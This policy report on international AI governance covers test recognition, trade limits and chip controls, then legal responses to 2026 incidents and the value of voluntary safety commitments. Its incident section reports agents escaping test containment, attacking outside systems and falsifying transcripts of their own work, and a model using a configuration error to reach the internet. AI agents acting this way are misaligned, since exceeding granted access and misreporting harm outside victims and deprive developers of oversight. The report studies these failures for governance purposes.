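Mutual recognition would save developers money on repeated tests. If six countries each required a $4 million test, a developer would spend $24 million to enter all six markets, but only $4 million if the countries accepted one another's results. The economist Lucian Cernat estimated in 2023 that mutual recognition agreements raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent. The effect on frontier AI would probably be smaller, since a few million dollars is a tiny part of what a frontier model costs.

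The TBT Agreement encourages governments to accept foreign test results if they provide equivalent assurance. For AI models, that would require at least four things:

- **The same model.** Both countries must know which version of the weights the laboratory tested, and with which safeguards and tools. A test of a chatbot says little about an agent that can use the internet.
- **Comparable methods.** The laboratories must give a model similar prompts, tools and time, or their results will differ.
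- **Competent testers.** The agreement treats accreditation under international guidelines as evidence of competence, but those guidelines would have to cover tests of dangerous capabilities.
- **Notice of mistakes.** If an approved model later helps with an attack, the laboratory's government must tell the others quickly, and they must be free to suspend their recognition.

A country could recognise another country's test results without recognising the decisions based on them. If a British laboratory found that a model completed 18 of 100 hacking tasks, Canada could accept that result and still refuse the model, even if Britain had allowed it. An agreement that covers only test results is easier to negotiate than one that also covers decisions, because the two governments need not agree on how much risk is acceptable.

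Regulators take a long time to trust each other's checks. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories, but American officials did not finish assessing every EU country's inspectors until 2019. AI testers are still inventing their methods and lack the decades of experience that medicine inspectors had.

Duplicate tests can also be valuable. If two laboratories each missed 20 per cent of dangerous models and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 per cent would get past both. In practice their mistakes would often overlap, so the benefit would be smaller. Governments could begin by recognising each other's routine checks, such as whether a developer protects its weights from theft, and keep separate tests for the most severe dangers.

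### Trade limits on countries that stay out

Mutual recognition rewards governments for having good rules, and trade limits can punish those that have none. The usual model for such limits is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 4, its members had to ban imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later exports to them. They also restricted trade in some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the limits by showing that it complied with the treaty's rules. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

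The earlier example of five countries, each with its own frontier developer, shows how such limits discourage free riding. A government that dropped the safety rule would save $2 billion and lose $1 billion of protection against accidents by its own developer, so it would be $1 billion better off. If each of the other four countries then cut off trade worth $300 million to that country, it would lose $1.2 billion and be better off keeping the rule. With only three other members, the loss would be $900 million, too little to stop it from leaving. Trade limits therefore become more effective as more countries join.

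Members also lose money when they stop trading, so they have to be willing to carry out the threat. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from affordable substitutes that chemical companies found and a fund that helped poorer countries pay for them. Customs officers could inspect a cylinder of gas, whereas a model can cross a border as a file or as answers to questions.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, with similar limits on trade with those it does not certify. Its members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to export chips and other specialised inputs to them. The organisation itself would not need the power to punish anyone.

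Aviation already works a little like this. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator lowered Mexico's safety rating after finding that its supervision of airlines fell below international standards. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the regulator restored the rating in September 2023. This gave Mexico a strong reason to improve its supervision, even though American inspectors did not run its airlines.

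The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI. An official could not tell by examining a car whether its designers had used a model from an uncertified country. The ban might also conflict with WTO law, which generally forbids members to treat similar imports differently by country of origin. But supporters can cite a 2001 decision in which the WTO's Appellate Body accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as effectively as the United States required. The United States had made the rule flexible and had first tried in good faith to negotiate an agreement.

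### The Secure Chips Agreement

Chips are easier to control than finished models because they are physical and few companies can make them. Belfield therefore proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to support his proposed international AI agency. The agreement resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members supply nuclear material to other countries only under international safeguards. Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines to produce them, would refuse to export large numbers of chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by correcting the problem.

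Belfield expects governments to build the system in four steps:

1. Companies give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every sale to a registry. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, would be enough to start.
2. Inspectors check random chips against the registry. If a chip is missing, its last registered holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
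4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not follow the agency's safeguards.

Random checks could work well because a frontier training run needs so many chips. If smugglers had diverted one chip in a hundred, an inspector who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. A chip could show its location by answering a coded message. If it was supposed to be next to a server in Germany but was 8,000 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 53 milliseconds instead of arriving almost at once, because no signal travels faster than light.

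Belfield estimates that only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter, so the agreement would affect few ordinary customers. A country could not easily prepare for a ban by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The main producers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of governments could start the system.

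Belfield acknowledges three drawbacks. The agreement would encourage countries to smuggle chips, make their own or train models with less computation. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent needing an exclusive group's permission. China might see the agreement as hostile, although Belfield argues that, unlike ordinary export controls, it would give China a way to regain access.

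More efficient training would weaken this plan as much as it would weaken the agency. If training needed fewer chips, even small shipments would matter, and inspectors would have to track many more shipments.

### American chip controls in December 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The aim was to limit a rival's capabilities, so a Chinese developer could not gain access to the chips by following better safety practices. A Secure Chips Agreement would have to let developers gain access that way.

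The government has also been inconsistent about what China may buy. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. If each chip could perform a thousand trillion operations a second, together they could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of the H200 to China.

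In November, a week after issuing its rule on chips rented overseas, Commerce added seven companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues cite, Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025.

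Congress may make the controls harder to reverse. At the start of December it was considering adding several chip bills to the annual defence act. The latest version of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. This is close to the third step of Belfield's plan, although the requirement comes from a company rather than a treaty.

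Chip controls are the most powerful existing trade measure for AI, but they are an unreliable basis for a safety agreement. Because Washington approved 880,000 chips for China, its main rival, other governments might doubt that it would cut off a friendly country over weak safety rules. But if Washington permanently banned chip exports to China, it could no longer offer chips in return for safety commitments.

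### Trade pressure against safety rules

The countries with the most economic power may not want stricter safety rules. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. That December, the US Trade Representative's office warned that it might respond to EU rules by restricting European service companies, including the French AI developer Mistral.

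Such pressure can work. In June 2025 Canada withdrew a tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Unlike a safety law, the tax was a direct charge on American companies. But a government that gives up a tax to protect its exports might also delay an AI investigation.

The EU could soon face that choice. The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit, a Greek news site that cites a Bloomberg report. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their answers. Newsit adds that formal investigations could worsen tensions with the United States. The requests are some evidence that American pressure has not stopped the Commission from enforcing the AI Act. A better test will be whether it imposes a large fine when it thinks the law requires one.

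The European Parliament warns, without naming a country, that outside interference could weaken the EU's standards. It wants the Commission to coordinate export controls, investment checks and the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU retaliate against economic threats. The EU also has a large market that American developers would not want to lose. But its companies depend on American cloud services and chips, and the Parliament complains that China has repeatedly restricted exports of the rare earths that chipmakers need.

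In August 2025, Trump threatened to withhold chips from countries that he thought regulated American companies too much. The threat is awkward for supporters of a Secure Chips Agreement such as Belfield, who wants to withhold chips from countries that regulate AI too little. Published criteria and joint decisions by several chip-producing countries would make such a threat harder to carry out under the agreement, but the United States could still restrict its own exports outside it.

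## How each instrument applied when AI agents left their tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems during model testing or training. Every instrument is hard to apply to these incidents, because no customer was using the agents and at least one of the models was never meant for release.

### What happened

In June, OpenAI agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents left an internal test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then discovered that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection.

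*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) also describes an incident in May, when OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

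The table combines these accounts with dates from OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face attack and from an Anadolu Agency report on Anthropic's tests. A dash marks a step with no firm public date.

| Incident | Date | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim or a government | Public disclosure | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | – | No formal report to the EU's AI Office by 18 September | 11 September, by independent researchers | AI Office in contact with OpenAI by 18 September |
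| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | – | By 19 October, OpenAI had not said whether it had told the AI Office | By 19 October | European Commission raised attacks on Australian sites with its scientific panel on 9 October |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself; OpenAI told the AI Office before going public | 16 July by Hugging Face, by 22 July by OpenAI | Commission requests in October and on 6 November; FTC investigation |
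| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Apparently late July | Anthropic told the Commission before going public | 30 July | Commission requests in October and on 6 November; FTC investigation |

A duty to report incidents is of little use if the developer does not notice them. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and outsiders revealed the RubyGems incident about four months after it happened. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

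### Pledges and outside testers

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed several voluntary commitments before the incidents, but most dealt with other subjects. Neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments included a deadline for reporting an accident or a promise to warn the victim. The White House Accord, which does cover hacking by models, came two months after the Hugging Face attack.

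The exception was the EU's code of practice, which both companies had signed. OpenAI seems to have met the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches in the Hugging Face case. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and went public by 22 July, so it told the Commission within two days.

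Apparently prompted by the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed over 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three breaches, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes. The American pledges did not commit companies to such a search.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about its smaller incidents. It did not report the RubyGems incident or a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases and published an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

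Outside testing, which many reformers want to make compulsory, contributed to Anthropic's accidents. The faulty configuration was at Irregular, the company's testing partner, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen included independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of agents. A law that requires more outside tests will give more organisations access to models with weak safeguards, so it should also require testers to contain those models securely. California could include this requirement in its criteria for verification bodies.

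### What American law required

The laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect by July, so California's SB 53 was the main American statute on frontier models. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Hugging Face attack does not clearly meet the conditions for any of them.

| Kind of incident | Further condition | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
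| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Nothing near this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce the deception | Arguable |

The strongest case for a duty to report is in the last row. According to Herbosch, about 1,200 agents got around the barriers that isolated them from one another, about 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of their own work. California could argue that agents able to organise an attack and hide their actions make a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI could reply that the attack came nowhere near causing one. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*,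 a proposal from the legal research institute LawAI, says that a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence.

LawAI also notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack passed SB 53's compute threshold.

No report to California about any of the incidents is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none was filed, because the state keeps reports confidential and publishes only a yearly summary without names. If OpenAI filed a report, the law required it to include only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description.

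No federal statute on frontier models applied. The Los Angeles Times commentary criticized Americans for treating the Hugging Face attack as "a giant oopsie". The FTC is using its consumer protection powers to investigate both companies, and Virkkunen said that several states were investigating too.

Prosecutors could also try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. LawAI thinks they have a plausible argument, but a court would have to decide whose intent counts when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers that recklessly cause unauthorised access. That would fit these cases better, since a company that runs a hacking test with poor containment puts other people's systems at risk even if it intends no attack.

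The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would probably have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which ended a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The same is true of the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut a model down. Such a power could have prevented a second attack if someone had told the department about the first. An export order like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June would have been even less useful, because it limits who may use a model and no outsider was using these agents.

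### Does the EU AI Act cover a model in testing?

Legislators wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. An incident counts if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
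- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Herbosch finds only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but Herbosch thinks judges have good reason to follow them because the reporting duty is meant to alert regulators to emerging dangers.

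The other dispute is whether the Act applies before a model goes on sale. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, though not tests in real-world conditions. Several lawyers conclude that it did not cover the summer's incidents. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing but said they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

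This compromise is awkward because, on the official's reading, a developer could contain its agents badly for months without breaking the Act, then become subject to it when they escaped. The Commission would want to judge the precautions the developer took before the escape, when by its own account the rules did not apply. The exception for real-world tests doesn't solve the problem, because the Act defines them as planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose.

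The critics' reading also has the odd result that a developer could ignore the danger created by compulsory tests. The Act requires developers to attack their own models to find dangers, and to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

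In the Hugging Face case, the Commission may be able to avoid the dispute because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, took part in the attack alongside the internal model. Herbosch argues that a report on Sol's role would also have to describe the internal model's role, since the duty covers all relevant information about an incident. That argument would not apply to a future attack by unreleased models alone.

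### The Commission's requests

The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not escape.

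Accounts differ on how closely the October requests dealt with the incidents. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission asked for details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. But Virkkunen told reporters on 9 November that the earlier requests were general ones to the largest companies, following the Commission's first requests in August. She said the specific questions about incidents had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November.

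In those November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

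As of 4 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which were expected in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

All four incidents in the table happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that already applied, as Tech Policy Press notes. If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies may object to them because of this timing. A failure to report that continued after that date, such as OpenAI's silence on RubyGems, might be easier to punish than the original escape, if the incident was serious enough to report.

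### What Australia could do about a foreign developer

Australia has no law on frontier models comparable to SB 53 or the EU's rules, so it would have to rely on older statutes. Its Criminal Code covers hacking from abroad if the result occurs in Australia. But the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Australian law can attribute intent to a company whose culture tolerated the offence, though prosecutors would struggle to prove such tolerance when the access resulted from a test that went wrong.

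Privacy law might be more useful. The Privacy Act prohibits foreign companies that do business in Australia from collecting personal information unlawfully or unfairly. Australia could use it only if the agents had collected such information from the portal. The Act's rules on notifying people of a data breach would apply to the Australian government, which holds the data, and not to the developer. The government might not know about the breach until the developer told it.

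In either case, the best evidence would be the agents' records, which OpenAI holds. If the company refused to hand them over, Australian investigators would probably need help from American authorities. Trade law would not stop them from asking, because the CPTPP's source-code clause protects only owners from member countries, and the United States is not a member.

No formal international channel for AI incidents existed in June or July. The network of testing institutes compares test methods and does not pass on warnings. The channel that the United States and China agreed to in September covers only those two countries. Even with such a channel, the American government could have warned Australia only if it knew about the breach, and OpenAI had no clear federal duty to report it.

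Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Virkkunen is also seeking cooperation through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk.

### Missing duties, definitions and powers

New reporting duties would have helped the victims most. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require a developer to warn organisations attacked by its agents. SB 53 also lacks a clear duty to look for incidents, so a developer that monitors its agents less has fewer incidents to report. LawAI wants California to require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to keep the evidence for five years.

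California and the EU already require incident reports, but it is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident qualifies, mostly because of how the rules define an incident. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 asks officials to recommend a new definition that includes such losses of control. LawAI proposes that an autonomous cyber-attack, or a model's escape from its developer's controls, should be reportable whether or not it hurts anyone. It would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold or still in training.

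The EU could clarify its guidelines without amending the Act, although a court could still reject the Commission's reading. Herbosch wants the guidelines to cover attacks by a model and near misses that reveal a greater danger. This broader definition would produce more reports for a small office to read, and it might make developers more reluctant to admit mistakes. He therefore suggests that regulators protect developers that report incidents from penalties, as aviation regulators do.

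California and Australia would still lack investigative powers even with better definitions. SB 53 does not let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, so LawAI wants the office to have the power to compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved. Australia would need a similar power over any developer that offers models there, backed by a penalty the developer could not avoid by keeping its staff and servers abroad.

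The Commission already has most of these powers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three European campaign groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge it to use them all if necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also say the EU must get better at checking developers' claims itself. But if the critics are right about the research exemption, the Commission could not use these powers over an unreleased model until the developer put it on sale.

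## Do companies keep promises that nobody can enforce?

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched old test records and paused some of their training, although no known legal order required either. Supporters of voluntary commitments can cite this as evidence that companies act responsibly without compulsion, while critics can cite a promise to pause that Anthropic had withdrawn in February. Researchers have systematically checked one set of promises, the White House commitments of 2023.

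### A score for the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They used the commitments' own wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, giving 480 company-indicator pairs. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: storing the weights securely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.

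For each pair, the researchers gathered what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two of them scored the pair separately, giving the company the point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

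| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

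Wang and colleagues give two averages for the security of weights, apparently because they score Palantir, a data analysis company, at zero in one place and at full marks in another. With either score, at least ten of the 16 companies earned no points for security. The high score for watermarks overstates what companies did, because eight of them made no models that produce audio or images and received those points automatically. One of these eight with 11 of the 30 points would have earned only 7 of the 26 that applied to it, or 27 per cent.

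The study's main limit is that it measures disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it scored the same as one that left them unguarded. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, and companies have a good reason not to describe their security to thieves. If the companies had kept 80 per cent of their promises and published evidence for two thirds of those, they would have scored 53 per cent.

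The true figure could also be lower than the score, because the researchers accepted companies' documents as accurate and gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the child protection point for working with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps advertise the models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored well because their business practices already fitted the commitments.

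### The Seoul commitments

Nobody has scored the Seoul commitments of 2024 in the same way, but it is easier to check whether each company published its safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In March 2025, the non-profit evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, 10 of them among the original 16 signatories. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February, just before the summit or as it opened, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI published only a draft, however, and took about six months to produce the final version it had promised within three.

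*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of the published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could therefore keep its promise to publish a framework without committing itself to much.

The vaguer promises led to disputes that nobody had the authority to settle. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

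### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Publishing a framework costs a company little, but a company that stops work on a new model can lose customers. Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Under version 2.2, which applied from May 2025, a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons needed safeguards called ASL-3. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic would "pause training" until it was. A footnote weakened this promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would admit the overall risk and press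 the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It ties delay to what competitors do, and only for "highly capable" models. Initially, this category meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks the safeguards that a model needs | Pause training until the required security is in place | No general duty to pause |
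| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Same duty | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Same duty | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards | May lower its own requirements | No duty to delay |

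The last row describes a close race against a careless rival, which is when the public may most need somebody to slow down. Anthropic argues that slowing down alone would not help, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen".

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that the federal government had not acted on safety, and that the company might be unable to build the safeguards for later models alone. It cited a RAND report which found that nobody could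 yet defend model weights against the most capable state attackers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

These are serious arguments, but the footnote in version 2.2 shows that Anthropic had already considered the problem of careless rivals while the pledge was still in force.

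It is unclear whether Anthropic broke its word. The written policy always allowed amendments, and the company published this one on the day it took effect, but some people had understood the pledge as permanent. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. Others had doubted for years that the pledge was so binding. An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and long-term benefit*, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that the post's author did not expect one. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, some outsiders concluded after the change that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

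Promises that nobody can enforce can still affect what a company does. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons questions and to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. It had also disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not used standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in some tests. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

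Anthropic says it could meet the ASL-3 requirements alone and at reasonable cost. It gave up its promise to pause when it expected the next requirements to cost far more. This fits the view that companies keep voluntary promises while doing so costs little, although one company's history is a small sample.

### Why developers paused in 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, both companies were pausing some of their work anyway.

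- **July:** OpenAI stopped its own staff from using a new model built for long tasks, after incidents in which it had worked around controls.
- **7 August:** OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of its hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on models that it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
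- **31 August:** Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- **September:** OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
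- **Late September:** OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, describes.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pauses brought "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

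Pledges can explain part of this. OpenAI's safety framework treats "Critical" hacking ability as a danger even before release, and the company slowed Astra because an internal assessment could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report, GPT-6.1 Astra also did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, attributes the decision to the company's own safety standards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, just as the highest threshold was starting to matter.

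The incidents explain the timing better. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face attack, and its September pause also followed an escape. Anthropic had just given up its general duty to pause, and on 14 August it had argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. It still paused, so a company can stop without a pledge. Any developer whose agents were breaking into other companies' systems would also have had ordinary reasons, such as the risk of lawsuits, to stop and repair its own systems.

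Fear of regulation is harder to assess. President Trump opposed new federal legislation, so under the threat-of-regulation model, the prospect of a new American statute gave the companies little reason to hold back. The European Commission, the FTC and the Commerce Department were more immediate threats because they could act under existing law, but no public document shows that any of them caused a pause.

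Both companies were also preparing to go public, and OpenAI was losing safety staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that without a pause, more of its researchers would have left. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check its own models.

The pauses therefore show that a developer will sometimes make a sacrifice without being ordered to. They are much weaker evidence that it would do so at other times, because each pause came soon after an accident, while regulators were watching.

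### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Older industries have longer records of voluntary promises. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies lost public trust and feared new laws. Their trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow common codes on pollution and safety. In its early years, the programme did not require outside checks, and members that broke their promises faced no real penalty.

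In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They compared plants of similar size in the same line of business, using the emissions that about 3,600 plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how toxic each chemical was. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suspected that some firms had joined to improve their reputation without changing their conduct.

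Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion with data to 2001. They used a statistical method to correct for companies' choice to join, because dirtier companies might have improved slowly whether or not they joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

In a separate study, however, they found that the same programme reduced accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If AI developers behave the same way, they will keep promises that protect their own systems, such as a promise to guard model weights, more reliably than promises that mainly protect other people.

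American nuclear power had a more successful programme. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with large improvements in safety. The utilities knew that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. The institute also had help that Responsible Care lacked, because its ratings affected insurance premiums and a federal regulator could close a plant. When the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had slept on duty, the institute told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate. The company's two top executives left the following year.

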